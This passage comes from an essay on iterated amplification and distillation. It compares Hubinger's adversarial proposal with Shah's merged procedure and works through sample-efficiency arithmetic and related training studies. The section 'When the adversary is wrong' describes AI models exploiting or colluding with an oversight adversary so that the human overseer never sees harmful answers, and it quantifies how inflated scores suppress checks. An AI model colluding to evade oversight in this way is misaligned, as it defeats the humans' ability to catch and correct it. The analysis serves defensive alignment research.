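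With the checks, the model taught itself 22 further lengths, from seven digits to 28, and training ended when it failed to master 29 digits. The final version could still add numbers of up to 29 digits without intermediate steps, with at least 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and zero from 35 on. Zhang and Parkes describe the method as efficient with data but very inefficient with computation.

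This single model carried its weights from one round to the next, but the rounds were still distinct because it had to reach a set accuracy at one length before training on the next. Developers can therefore use one model and still train it in separate rounds. The checks are harder to transfer. Swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum, so differing answers reveal a mistake, but few questions about defending a network have an equivalent form that would expose a mistake.

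When one model both answers and improves answers, training one skill can affect the other. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a theory of this for a model that makes a first attempt at a problem and then refines it repeatedly. If training only teaches the model to give its refined answers immediately, then after n rounds its k-th attempt is equivalent to the original model's attempt number

n + k

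After three rounds, for instance, the first attempt is as good as the original model's fourth. If training instead only makes each refinement do more, the k-th attempt is equivalent to the original model's attempt number

(n + 1)(k − 1) + 1

In principle, after three rounds the second attempt matches the original model's fifth, while the first attempt doesn't improve. In practice, the first attempt also improved because both skills use the same parameters. Training both together lets the first answer benefit from the stronger refinements. But the gains shrink as the answers approach the point where another refinement would make no difference, and repeating the same procedure can't take the merged model past that point.

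Experiments with larger language models show a similar levelling off. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, rose from 21% to 66% on four mathematics benchmarks in 30 training steps. By step 50 it had slipped to 65%, while the average answer had grown from about 15,900 tokens to 20,100. *ReSAIL* (2026) found that repeated self-distillation didn't guarantee continued improvement for a smaller model that acted as an agent. Developers using a staged design could compare each new model with the last and keep the better one, but in a merged run they have to save and test copies along the way, or they may not notice that the model has stopped improving.

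## Whether training during amplification makes distillation unnecessary

Hubinger's *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019) falls between the staged and single-run designs. It trains the model while H is still working through a tree of questions, but it also has separate phases for distillation and iteration. Rohin Shah asked what those phases were for, and he and Hubinger briefly discussed whether a model that already trains during amplification still needs a distillation step.

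### Hubinger's adversarial proposal

In a large tree of questions, A can already answer many of the subquestions well, so it learns little from H's work on them. To make better use of H's time, Hubinger added a second model, the adversary, which predicts how good A's answers are so that H can concentrate on the ones it expects to be poor. He took the idea from debate and developed it in conversation with Buck Shlegeris and Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's original proponents. He offered the proposal as a concrete way to approximate HCH and warned that it was not a plan for building an aligned general AI.

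In this proposal, A answers questions, predicts how H would split a question, and predicts what H would do with the subanswers. One network can do all three tasks because developers can phrase the predictions as questions too, such as "What should be done with this question?" A therefore replaces the separate human predictor from the 2018 experiments. The adversary scores A on all three tasks.

Training starts with amplification:

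1. Draw a question Q from the training questions or from an adversary that proposes new ones.
2. H either answers Q outright, which ends the procedure, or splits it into two subquestions.
3. A answers both subquestions, and the adversary scores each answer.
4. The subquestion whose answer scored lower becomes a new Q and goes through the same procedure from step 2. A's answer to the other subquestion stands.
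5. H combines the two answers into an answer to Q, or asks two more subquestions and returns to step 3.

A trains on the results, and the adversary trains to predict A's loss, which measures how far A's output was from the right one. The score is the negative of the predicted loss, so an answer with a loss of 3 should score −3, and a perfect answer should score 0. The procedure adds random noise to each score before comparing them in step 4, so H sometimes works on the answer that scored higher before the noise.

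In the distillation phase, A works without H. It splits Q into two subquestions, answers both and combines the answers. Training then makes A's direct answer to Q more like the combined answer. The adversary also trains in this phase.

The iteration phase runs the amplification procedure again, with A standing in for H on some decisions. When the adversary's confidence in A exceeds a threshold, α, A makes the decision; otherwise, H does. As A improves, it makes more of the decisions, leaving H only the cases where human judgment adds most.

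Hubinger uses "distillation" in an unusual sense. In Christiano's loop, the word means training A on the output of Amplify(H, A), which Hubinger's proposal does during the amplification phase. His distillation phase instead trains A on the output of Amplify(A, A), in which A fills H's role as well as its own.

### Shah's merged procedure

Shah thought developers kept the steps separate to avoid the problems of bootstrapping. But Hubinger's amplification phase already trains A on answers built from A's own answers, so it bootstraps anyway. Shah therefore suggested dropping the distillation and iteration phases and changing only step 4 of amplification.

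He also objected that step 4 always works through exactly one subquestion, however good or bad the two answers are. His replacement tosses a biased coin for each subquestion, with the bias depending on the score. Depending on the coin, the procedure either works through the subquestion or keeps A's answer, so it may work through neither, one or both. One version of the rule works through a subquestion with score S if

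S + ε < α + ε′

Here ε and ε′ are independent random draws from a Gumbel distribution, the same kind of noise that Hubinger uses. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution. With noise of the standard size, the chance of working through the subquestion is therefore

1 / (1 + e^(S − α))

An answer that scores α has a 50% chance, and the chance falls as the score rises. In Hubinger's step 4, the same noise gives the subquestion with score S₁ a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(S₁ − S₂)), where S₂ is the other subquestion's score. Hubinger's rule thus compares the two answers with each other, while Shah's compares each with a fixed standard.

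Take a question about how to defend a network, which H splits into one subquestion about the servers and one about the routers. A gives a decent answer about the servers, which scores −1, and a vague one about the routers, which scores −3. If α is −2, the two rules give these chances:

| Subquestions worked through | Hubinger's rule | Shah's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 20% |
| Routers only | 88% | 53% |
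| Servers only | 12% | 7% |
| Both | 0% | 20% |

Under either rule, the most likely outcome is that only the router question is worked through, and the procedures can then continue in the same way. H splits the router question into questions about two log files. A answers one, H reads the other file, and H combines the results into a report on the routers. H then combines this report with A's answer about the servers to make a plan, which A learns to give directly. The adversary can also compare the report with A's vague answer about the routers to learn whether −3 was a fair score. It has no similar check on A's answer about the servers.

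The rules differ more when the two answers are equally good or equally bad. If both score −5, Shah's rule works through both subquestions 91% of the time, while Hubinger's always leaves one bad answer in place. If both score −0.2, Shah's rule accepts both answers 74% of the time, while Hubinger's still sends H to work on one of them. Shah's rule therefore seems better once the scores are reliable. But under Shah's rule, a long series of bad scores could make H work through most of the tree, whereas Hubinger's follows one subquestion at a time.

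In the same year, Evans and colleagues proposed a related project to find out whether varying the amount of computation by input could make iterated amplification more robust and efficient. One way to decide which inputs get extra computation would be to use an adversary's scores.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger replied that he had considered merging everything, and that his amplification procedure "basically already does that". He didn't claim that his phases avoided bootstrapping. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* had described the distillation step as not strictly necessary. He kept it for sample efficiency, because it allows more training without more calls to H. For example, once H has worked through 1,000 questions, A could split and answer another 100,000 on its own and train on the results while H is asleep.

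Hubinger agreed that merging iteration into amplification was probably a good idea. However, developers would then have to adjust α gradually, because the adversary performs very badly at first. In his phased version, the adversary has already had a lot of training when iteration begins, so α can stay fixed. If 10% of A's predictions of H's decisions pass the threshold at the start of the phase and 60% pass it later, H's share falls from 90% to 40% without anyone changing α.

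Shah replied that his version could also provide the extra training, since it doesn't work through either subquestion if both answers score well enough. He thought developers could get whatever sample efficiency they wanted by tuning α, and accepted that a schedule for changing α might make sense.

Neither took the argument further. Shah's last comment, "Ah, yeah, I see it now", was about a sign in a formula, not a concession about distillation. He had thought that two of the adversary's losses should subtract its prediction from the true loss, but Hubinger had added the prediction instead. Hubinger explained that the adversary predicts the negative of the loss, so if the true loss is 3, a correct prediction is −3, and the two add up to zero, as they should.

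### Training without H

Shah's answer only partly addresses Hubinger's point. Even if Shah's rule accepts A's answers about the servers and the routers, H still has to split the original question and combine the answers. At best, tuning α reduces H's work to one split and one combination for each question that H can't answer outright. In Hubinger's distillation phase, A also does the splitting and combining, so H does nothing.

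Hubinger and Shah also used α differently. Hubinger's α controls when A can take over H's decisions, while Shah's controls when to work through a subquestion. This may be why Shah thought tuning α would be enough.

Combining Shah's step 4 with the stand-in from Hubinger's iteration phase easily closes the gap. A then splits and combines whenever the adversary is confident that A can do so as H would. The table compares this combination with the original procedures.

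| Procedure | Who splits and combines | Subquestions worked through at each split |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's amplification | H | One |
| Hubinger's distillation | A | None |
| Hubinger's iteration | A where the adversary is confident, otherwise H | One |
| Shah's version | H | None, one or two |
| Shah's version with a stand-in for H | A where the adversary is confident, otherwise H | None, one or two |

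With the stand-in for H, H doesn't have to work on some questions. If the adversary is confident about A's split, both of its answers, and its combination, A trains on the same small tree it would have used in the distillation phase. Shah was therefore right that one procedure can include distillation as a special case, but that procedure needs the stand-in, which he had proposed to drop along with the iteration phase.

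The merged procedure can also provide as much extra training as the distillation phase. If each of the four checks passes 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of questions need no call to H. Developers who want 100,000 such examples could draw about 244,000 questions and set aside the ones that need H. The examples would probably be better on average than those from the distillation phase, which uses A's trees regardless of the adversary's assessment. They would also tend to be easier, so A may learn less from them.

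Hubinger later moved towards a single procedure. In his 2020 overview, he describes imitative amplification as one training loop with no separate distillation phase. He adds that A can take H's place a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident, and refers to the 2019 proposal for a way to do this. He expected the result to be effectively the same as using H every time.

That holds only if A is a good substitute for H. If A makes 90% of the decisions and 5% of those are wrong, then 4.5% of all decisions are wrong, in addition to any mistakes by H. A also has to be more confident when it is more likely to be right, or it will save human effort on the wrong questions.

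*Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020), another of Hubinger's proposals, also describes a procedure that decides, partly at random, whether calling H is worthwhile. Copies of the amplified system debate a question, and A learns both from the result of the debate and by imitating the amplified system's answers. If every debate stops after one argument, the procedure reduces to imitative amplification. The procedure trains A continuously but regularly copies A into a separate target network, much as the 2018 experiments used an averaged copy of the model. Like the 2019 proposal, it is a design without experiments, so it shows how Hubinger's thinking changed but not how well a merged procedure would work.

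### Distillation as a function and as a phase

"Distillation" can refer to a function of training, which is to teach a fast model to give the answers of a slow system, or to a phase of training that takes place while amplification is paused.

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) describes distillation by its function, explaining that amplification increases capability and distillation increases efficiency. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) instead describes distillation as a phase, with distinct systems that train one after another.

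Training during amplification makes a separate distillation phase unnecessary, but it still performs the function of distillation. When A trains on H's plan for defending the network, it learns to give a similar plan in one call. Shah's procedure can train A this way after every question.

The 2018 experiments support this reading because they had no separate distillation phase. But they used a human predictor in place of H, so they support a merged procedure with such a predictor, not Shah's original version, in which H makes every split.

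Training a model to take over H's decisions doesn't require a separate phase either. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* mentions that systems can learn to find good subquestions and combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues expected that H might eventually let a very sophisticated model choose the subquestions.

Training on A's own trees may have a benefit that Hubinger's reply to Shah left out. He considered it a main advantage of iterated amplification that A learns to match the answers from its own tree, because people can then recover the reasoning behind an answer by having A split the question, then its subquestions, and so on. If A has learned only from trees that H split, it might give H's answer to a question but split the question differently, and its own tree could then produce a different answer. Training on its own trees directly reduces this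 mismatch.

The adversary could make such trees much easier to review. If every question splits in two, a tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions. A reviewer looking for a mistake could start at the top and follow the lower-scoring subquestion at each level, reading ten questions in total. With a perfect adversary, the number of questions to read grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. The method would recover some of the reasoning that distillation hides, as long as training had made A's answers match its trees. But a merged procedure with a stand-in for H could also train A to match its trees, so this isn't an argument for a separate phase.

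A can also match its own tree and still be wrong. If it answers "no intrusion" to every question about the network, splitting the question will always give the same answer. Training without H can't correct this, because it uses no judgment from outside A. Unchecked errors could also multiply, as they did in Zhang and Parkes's addition experiments. Training without H should therefore wait until A can split and combine questions well.

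Hubinger's phases provide this delay, but a merged procedure can too, if the threshold for replacing H starts very strict and is relaxed later. A distillation phase is then an abrupt switch from H making the decisions to A making them. One practical benefit of the abrupt switch is that it gives developers an obvious point to test A and the adversary before training continues without H.

### When the adversary is wrong

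The adversary determines which answers H examines. At the start of training, when A's answers are at their worst, the adversary's scores carry no information about quality. In Hubinger's amplification phase, H therefore works through one of the two subquestions more or less at random, but in Shah's version H might work through neither. If every score is near 0 at first and α is −2, Shah's procedure accepts both answers 78% of the time.

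Developers could avoid this by starting with a much higher α and lowering it as the scores became more reliable. At α = 3, the procedure would work through both subquestions 91% of the time. But developers would have to decide when the scores were reliable enough, and neither Hubinger nor Shah proposed a test for this. Bad answers would enter the training data if developers lowered α too soon, and H would spend time on answers that were already good if they waited too long.

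Even a well-trained adversary may be too confident about some kinds of question. If A always misreads one type of log file and the adversary gives those answers a high score of −0.1, most of the misreadings will stand, and A will train on plans that include them. The adversary can learn to correct this error only when H's work produces a better answer to compare, which rarely happens for answers with high scores. Too little confidence is easier to correct, because H then checks answers that turn out to be good, and the adversary can learn to score them higher.

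The noise in Shah's rule still sends some high-scoring answers to H. At α = −2, an answer that scores −0.1 has a 13% chance of a check. But if the developers lower α to −7 to save human effort, the chance falls to 0.1%, which removes nearly all the checks that would reveal whether the adversary deserves its influence. A simple remedy is to give Shah's biased coin a minimum chance of, say, 2% for every subquestion, whatever its score.

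Random checks don't help if H never asks the right subquestion. Irving pointed out that people may find it hard to think of a subquestion that reveals a flaw in an amplification tree. If H asks only about servers and routers, but the intruder got in through an employee's laptop, both answers can be excellent and the plan will still fail. In a debate, the opposing model could bring up the laptop. Hubinger's adversary can suggest whole training questions, but once H has split a question, the adversary only scores the answers to H's subquestions.

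The adversary could also miss mistakes in A's more sophisticated answers if it is much weaker than A. Hubinger was concerned about either model becoming much stronger than the other, and suggested letting each call the other to increase its own abilities. In *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah discusses a different kind of adversary, which searches for situations in which a model stops being corrigible, and says it should be more capable than the model so that it can find all of them. Letting the two models call each other would help keep their abilities similar, but it wouldn't obviously keep the adversary more capable.

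If A learned to exploit the adversary, the scores would become misleading even without a difference in ability. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR AI, argues that such exploitation is more likely when a helper model directly provides the main model's training signal, or when the main model understands its own situation. Hubinger's design avoids the most direct form of this pressure as long as A trains to match answers instead of to earn high scores. But bad answers that happen to score well are still less likely to reach H, and they can enter the training data for harder questions.

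Hubinger's more serious concern was collusion. If both models had learned goals of their own, they could cooperate to make it "arbitrarily unlikely" that H ever saw a particular question. Under Shah's rule, each point added to a high score reduces the chance of a check by a factor of about 2.7. If A gave harmful advice about the routers, the adversary scored it at 12, and α was −2, H would work through that question about once in 1.2 million times.

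Capping scores at 0 would make this harder. If a loss can't be negative, a correct prediction never scores above 0, so developers can treat any higher score as 0. With this cap and α at −2, every subquestion would have at least a 12% chance of being checked under Shah's rule. The cap would do little under Hubinger's rule, because the adversary could send H to the other subquestion by giving it an extremely low score.

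Even Shah's rule would lose this protection if A could take H's place. The procedure might work through the router question, but the adversary could approve A's own way of splitting the question and combining the answers, and H would still not see the question. Developers would need to send some questions to H at random, using a rule that neither model could influence.

Random checks would still miss a model that misbehaves only when given an input that nobody can produce during training, such as the factors of RSA-2048. This can happen without collusion, because the adversary never gets a bad answer to score. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* leaves this problem and collusion open.

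## Sample efficiency under each design

Hubinger kept his distillation phase for the sake of sample efficiency, but a design can save one resource by spending another. Four costs need separate accounts:

- **Human calls** are the occasions on which H splits a question or combines sub-answers.
- **Model calls** are the runs of A, and of helpers such as H′ or the adversary, that go into producing an answer.
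- **Training examples** are the questions and answers that A needs in order to learn a task.
- **Total computation** is all the machine work, including the updates to A's parameters.

The 2018 experiments needed only thousands or tens of thousands of calls to H per task, but about twice the computation of supervised learning. Christiano and colleagues expect learning to split questions to remain less demanding than learning the whole task, because splitting a question with A's help is strictly easier than answering it without that help. This is a reason to expect some advantage, but not an estimate of how large it will be on questions less regular than those in their toy tasks.

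### Why A doesn't simply learn from H

Shah had used his doubling example to explain the method to Issa Rice, a forum user. In that example, 2¹³ copies of Shah can eventually answer any question that Rice can. In the distillation step, a robot learns to do the same by observing the copies for long enough. Rice asked why the robot couldn't learn this by observing Rice instead.

Shah answered that it could, but very inefficiently. Developers can improve a distilled model by giving it more answers to learn from or by giving it better ones, which amplification is meant to produce. He thought alternating between the two would be much more efficient than only giving it more answers.

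He gave no figures, but invented ones show how this could work. Suppose that H's ability is 100 and that a model trained on N examples falls 2,000/√N below its teacher. With 10,000 of H's answers, the model reaches 80. Reaching 90 with H's answers alone takes 40,000 of them, and no number of them takes the model past 100. Now suppose that amplification adds 30 to the ability of the model H works with. The amplified system then has an ability of 110, so a new model trained on 10,000 of its answers reaches 90, for a total of 20,000 answers. The next two rounds produce models at 100 and 110.

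If amplification added only 20, each round would lose everything it gained, and developers would do better to collect more of H's answers. Shah's reply therefore depends on how much amplification adds. Shah also leaves out the model calls needed to produce each amplified answer.

Rice had suspected that amplification mattered because it supplied more data, whether or not the data was better. Shah insisted that the amplified system has to do better than the model alone, for example by writing better speeches or playing better chess. Rice's view came from Evans and colleagues, in whose version people answer the easiest tasks and demonstrate how to split harder ones. The model then splits the tasks, answers the parts, combines the answers and trains on the results. People can't demonstrate solutions to enough hard tasks, but the automated system can keep producing them for as long as it has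 computation available. Evans and colleagues compare this to learning mathematics from a textbook that has no solutions at the back.

Rice noticed that this seems to conflict with Cotra's summary and the 2018 paper, both of which describe a person doing the splitting. A person who has to work on every example is still a bottleneck, but the 2018 experiments automate most of that work with H′. Amplification improves the answers, but only automating H's part saves human calls and makes the answers plentiful. In the invented example, H works on 10,000 questions in every round after the first, unless H′ or A can take over.

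More training examples help only if the model can learn from them. Evans and colleagues point out that a small neural network can't learn to multiply large whole numbers in a single call, even from correct answers. More generally, a tree whose size grows exponentially with the size of the problem won't always fit into one call. For such tasks, producing extra examples would waste computation, even if each one took very little.

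Rice also wondered why the main texts said so little about efficiency. In her summary, Cotra described the resources needed for training as an open question that she hadn't explored. Shah guessed that Christiano would consider the method plausibly competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the extra human work could be a small fraction of the total. Shah found it very hard to predict how the method would compare with training in the style of GPT-2, an early language model.

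### Counting the questions H handles

For example, a tree with six levels in which every question above the bottom splits in two contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 questions. H answers the bottom questions directly and handles each of the others by splitting it and combining the sub-answers.

Full recursion sends all 63 questions to H. Hubinger's amplification follows one path from top to bottom, so H handles six questions. In one staged step, H handles only the top question and A answers both subquestions. In Hubinger's distillation phase, H handles no questions.

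In Shah's version, the number depends on p, the chance that the procedure works through any given subquestion. H always handles the top question. On average, H also handles 2p questions at the second level, (2p)² at the third, and so on, for a total of

1 + 2p + (2p)² + (2p)³ + (2p)⁴ + (2p)⁵

The table also counts calls to A and the answers that A can train on. It leaves out the adversary's calls.

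| Procedure | Questions H handles | Calls to A | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recursion | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Hubinger's amplification | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| One staged step | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hubinger's distillation pass | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Shah's version, p = 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shah's version, p = 0.25 | About 2 | About 4 | About 2 |
| Shah's version, p = 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Shah's version, p = 1 | 63 | 62 | 63 |

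Except for the distillation pass, every procedure in the table requires H to handle one question per target, so a design is not more sample-efficient just because H handles fewer questions per tree. Full recursion requires H to handle 63 times as many questions as a staged step, but it also produces 63 times as many targets. To produce 10,000 targets, developers could run about 159 full trees, 1,667 of Hubinger's paths or 10,000 staged steps, and H would handle about 10,000 questions in each case.

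A learns different things from different targets. In a full tree, 32 of the 63 targets come from the bottom level, where A probably needs the least help. If the tree is about defending a network, H spends about half of the 63 questions reading log files that A may already read well. Hubinger's path produces one target per level, and a staged step produces one target for whichever question the developers draw.

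Choosing the right questions can also make the targets more accurate. Suppose A answers each subquestion correctly 90% of the time, at every level and independently of its other answers. H never makes a mistake, but one wrong sub-answer makes the combined answer wrong. With two subquestions, a staged step then gives a correct top answer 0.9² = 81% of the time.

Hubinger's path does worse with randomly chosen subquestions. The top answer then depends on five unchecked answers from A, one at each split, and is correct only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, even though H has handled six questions instead of one. With a perfect adversary, if exactly one of A's two answers at a split is wrong, H always works on that one. A split then fails only when both answers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time, so accuracy rises to 0.99⁵, or 95%.

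Shah's version benefits even more. If the procedure works through exactly the subquestions A got wrong, p is 0.1 and H handles only 1.25 questions per tree on average. This corrects every mistake, so the top answer is always right. With the same number of checks spread at random, it is right 79% of the time. A real adversary would fall between these cases. A real A would usually do worse on harder questions, which makes working further down the tree more worthwhile than it is here.

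The other gain comes from targets that A makes without H. These require no human calls, but they help only when the answer A assembles from its sub-answers is better than its direct answer. If A splits questions and combines sub-answers as well as H does, two sub-answers that are each right 90% of the time give an assembled answer that is right 81% of the time. Training on that answer should help with questions A gets right 60% of the time, but would probably do harm on questions A gets right 90% of the time.

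### Christiano's overhead formula

Human calls are only part of the bill. In the March 2017 essay that set out the full scheme, Christiano estimated how much more it would cost than ordinary reinforcement learning:

overhead = F₁ + F₂ × F₃

F₁ is the slowdown from learning a reward and making the model robust, for instance because A has to train on inputs that someone designed to make it misbehave. F₂ is the number of calls to the overseer for each call to A, and F₃ is the cost of one call to the overseer compared with one call to A. Christiano said he would be happy with

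10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%

Here the overseer costs 1,000 times as much as A but judges only one in every 10,000 of A's answers. If it had to judge one in 100, the second term would rise from 10% to 1,000%, and training would cost about eleven times as much as without the scheme. Using a stronger overseer therefore requires either a bigger budget or fewer calls to it.

Christiano later put this as a rule of thumb that if the overseer takes ten times the resources to run that the model does, training should call the overseer less than a tenth as often as the model. This requires semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm receives ratings for only some of its attempts but must learn from all of them. A commenter asked whether such learning could compete with standard reinforcement learning. Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving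 up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

The same arithmetic roughly fits the 2018 experiments, although they used imitation. Each answer took 6 to 20 calls to A and H′ (F₃), and there was one new answer for every ten that A trained on (F₂ = 10%). The second term is therefore between 60% and 200%, which is consistent with the doubling that Christiano and colleagues reported.

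Training can require a lot of human work even when the computational overhead is acceptable. If training makes 100 million calls to A, a ratio of 0.01% means 10,000 calls to the overseer. If a person spends an hour on each, as Christiano imagined, those calls take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The formula accounts for this only if F₃ includes H's time as well as machine time.

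In the longer term, he wanted the overhead to shrink towards zero as learning algorithms improved. He thought it plausible, but "far from certain", that F₁ would shrink this way, since deferring to people may not get harder as fast as the tasks do.

The formula covers one model, and a staged design trains several. Five models that each take equally long to train cost five times as much as one, which would swamp the other overheads. But early models are weaker and may need much less training. If each takes a fifth as long as the next, all the earlier ones together add at most

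1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

or 25% of the cost of the last model. If each takes half as long as the next, they add up to 100%. Developers could also reuse parameters from one round to the next, or merge the rounds into one run. Both save computation by giving up the fresh start that protects against hidden abilities.

### The designs side by side

The table compares the designs on all four costs. It assumes imitation throughout, except that nothing in Shah's or Hubinger's procedures depends on it.

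| Design | Human calls | Model calls | Training examples | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recursion by H | One question per example, with the whole tree for each top question | None | Mostly easy questions | Low, because people do the work |
| Staged, with H in every round | One question per example, in every round | A few per example | A fixed set for each round | One training run per round |
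| Automated rounds (Evans and colleagues) | Demonstrations and easy answers, mostly early on | A few per example, including splits and combinations | As many as computation allows | Repeated training on the model's own answers |
| Single run with H′ (Christiano and colleagues) | Thousands to tens of thousands per task, to train H′ | 3–10 each to A and H′ per example | Millions, each used about ten times | About twice that of supervised learning |
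| Hubinger's phases | One path per tree, none during distillation, fewer as A replaces H | Calls to A and the adversary at each split | Some from H, some from A alone | One model and an adversary |
| Shah's merged procedure | From one question per tree to all of them, depending on p | Calls to A and the adversary at each split | One for each question worked through | One model and an adversary |

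The staged design also lets developers reuse data, an advantage the table doesn't show. *Efficient feedback*, an essay on making better use of human judgments, distinguishes labelled data, which developers can collect once and use for many models, from ratings of a model's own attempts. Ratings apply to the answers one model gives, so developers need new ratings for each new model and whenever training changes a model's answers. In the staged design, a file of 10,000 amplified answers can train three candidates for A[n+1] without any more work from H. If H rates the candidates' answers instead, three candidates could need up to three times as many ratings as one would.

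The essay suggests several ways to use fewer ratings. Developers can train an evaluator to predict them, combine them with data that is easier to collect, or use active learning to focus human effort on the cases likely to teach the model most. It also mentions that comparisons may stay useful longer than scores. As a model improves, raters have to apply a stricter standard for a score of 7 out of 10, while a judgment that one answer is better than another remains usable.

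### Asking an expert only when the model is unsure

Researchers in imitation learning had to work with limited expert time before iterated amplification existed. A model that learns to drive from recordings of an expert is trained only on the situations the expert gets into, so one small mistake may put it somewhere the recordings don't cover. *Efficient feedback* cites 2010 work by Ross and Bagnell on asking people about the situations the learner actually reaches.

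DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the following year, turned this into a loop. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation with the right action, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. The expert's labels cover relevant situations, but the method can require many of them. SafeDAgger, a later version, adds a second model that predicts when the learner will depart from the expert, and consults the expert only then. Hubinger's adversary works much like this second model, but it directs H to parts of a question instead of moments on a drive.

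Reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict human judgments, also reduced the expert time needed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people without special expertise compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement from these comparisons, with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. The researchers also tried to save more effort by using active learning to choose the comparisons, but *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), a master's thesis on asking about the behaviour where the reward model is most uncertain, describes the results as mixed.

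Evans and colleagues suggested applying the same idea to model calls. A distilled model gives a quick answer in one call, and the amplified version gives a slower, usually better one in up to n calls. If n is 10 and the system uses the amplified version only for the 20% of questions on which the distilled model is unsure, it makes an average of three calls per question instead of ten. During training, the system could skip amplification for any kind of problem that the distilled model already answers perfectly.

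This works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Evans and colleagues cite a study finding that modern image-recognition networks are badly calibrated by default, though a simple adjustment to their confidence helps a lot. As an alternative, Evans and colleagues suggest running both the fast and slow versions on every training question and learning directly when the slow one is worth the extra computation. This uses more computation during training to save computation later.

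The strongest recent evidence comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report on training language models from human preferences. It doesn't involve splitting questions, but it compares training schedules that closely resemble the staged and single-run designs. In each case, a reward model learns from choices between two responses to a prompt, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learns from the reward model:

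- Offline training collects all the choices on responses from the original model, then fits the reward model and trains the language model once.
- Periodic training does this in rounds. It collects 400 batches of 64 choices on responses from the latest model, then trains new models from the original starting point on all the data so far.
- Online training updates both models a little after every batch.
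- Information-directed exploration adds an estimate of how uncertain the reward is to online training, and uses it to decide which responses to show the rater.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. Earlier studies of active exploration had reported two- to fivefold gains on a much narrower range of prompts. Asghari and colleagues project from the shape of the curves that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, but they trained on far fewer.

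In periodic training, shorter rounds make better use of the choices, because the rater sees responses closer to what the model would now produce, but they require more training runs. With 200,000 choices there are nearly eight rounds. Each round goes back over all the earlier data, so eight rounds process 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 blocks of data instead of eight, or 4.5 times as much. Asghari and colleagues call this computationally onerous and give it as their reason for updating the models continuously.

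Continuous updating brought back the instability that separate rounds are partly meant to prevent. In earlier online methods, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Developers could revert to a saved model or lower the learning rate, but either remedy reduced final performance. Asghari and colleagues avoided the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. They also kept the language model close to a running average of its past parameters, much as the 2018 experiments drew A's sub-answers from an averaged copy.

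Some of the reduction in human choices came from extra model calls. For each prompt shown to the rater, the online method samples 16 responses, and the rater compares two of them. It then samples 16 more for another prompt that the rater never sees, and the reward model alone supplies the signal. These signals correspond to targets made without H. The online method therefore uses 32 responses per human choice, compared with about four for offline training. If the full method samples at the same rate as the online one, its 20,000 choices require 640,000 responses, while 200,000 choices with offline training require about 800,000. The tenfold reduction in human choices would then need no more generated text overall.

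Selective querying can't be credited with the whole tenfold gain, because online training and the added constant also contributed. The rater was a reward model rather than a person. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had been trained on human choices. The same reward model determined how often each trained model beat the original, so the experiment measured how quickly a model can learn to score well with that particular reward model. The report also omits details needed to reproduce the results.

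The rater also made one choice on every prompt the method presented. The method selected only which responses to compare, whereas Hubinger's adversary and Shah's biased coin have to select which questions H can safely skip. Wrongly skipping a question leaves a mistake in A's training data, while poorly chosen responses only waste a comparison.

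## Evidence from game players and language models

Researchers have built systems that run a similar loop without a human overseer. In board games, a search through possible moves amplifies a neural network. Developers can also amplify a language model by letting it reason longer, sampling many answers, or having several copies debate.

### Expert Iteration in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested Expert Iteration on a 9 × 9 board in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, a slow method that ran 10,000 simulated games from a position and played the move it had explored most. The apprentice was a faster network that picked a move in one call. It learned to copy the expert, then became part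 of the next expert by steering its search towards promising moves.

After training on 400,000 positions, the first apprentice played about as well as the search it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by this apprentice won 97% of its games against the plain search. Calling the network made the search about half as fast, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. Distilling the search and amplifying the result was therefore a far better use of extra playing time than searching for longer, not counting the compute used to train the network.

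Anthony and colleagues also trained one apprentice to copy the move the search chose and another to copy the share of simulations the search gave to each move. The two were about equally good at predicting the chosen move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the apprentice that learned the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them. The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the apprentice can concentrate on the decisions that matter. In iterated amplification, training A on how strongly the amplified system favoured each possible answer, as well as on the answer it gave, might likewise help.

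The experiment then compared long rounds with short ones. In the batch version, the expert chose 243,000 moves in each of three rounds, and each new apprentice trained only on the latest set. The two online versions used much shorter rounds and reused old data. One added 24,300 moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000, while the other kept all its data and added 10% more each round. Both clearly outperformed the batch version over five training runs, and keeping all the data seemed marginally better than keeping only the latest moves.

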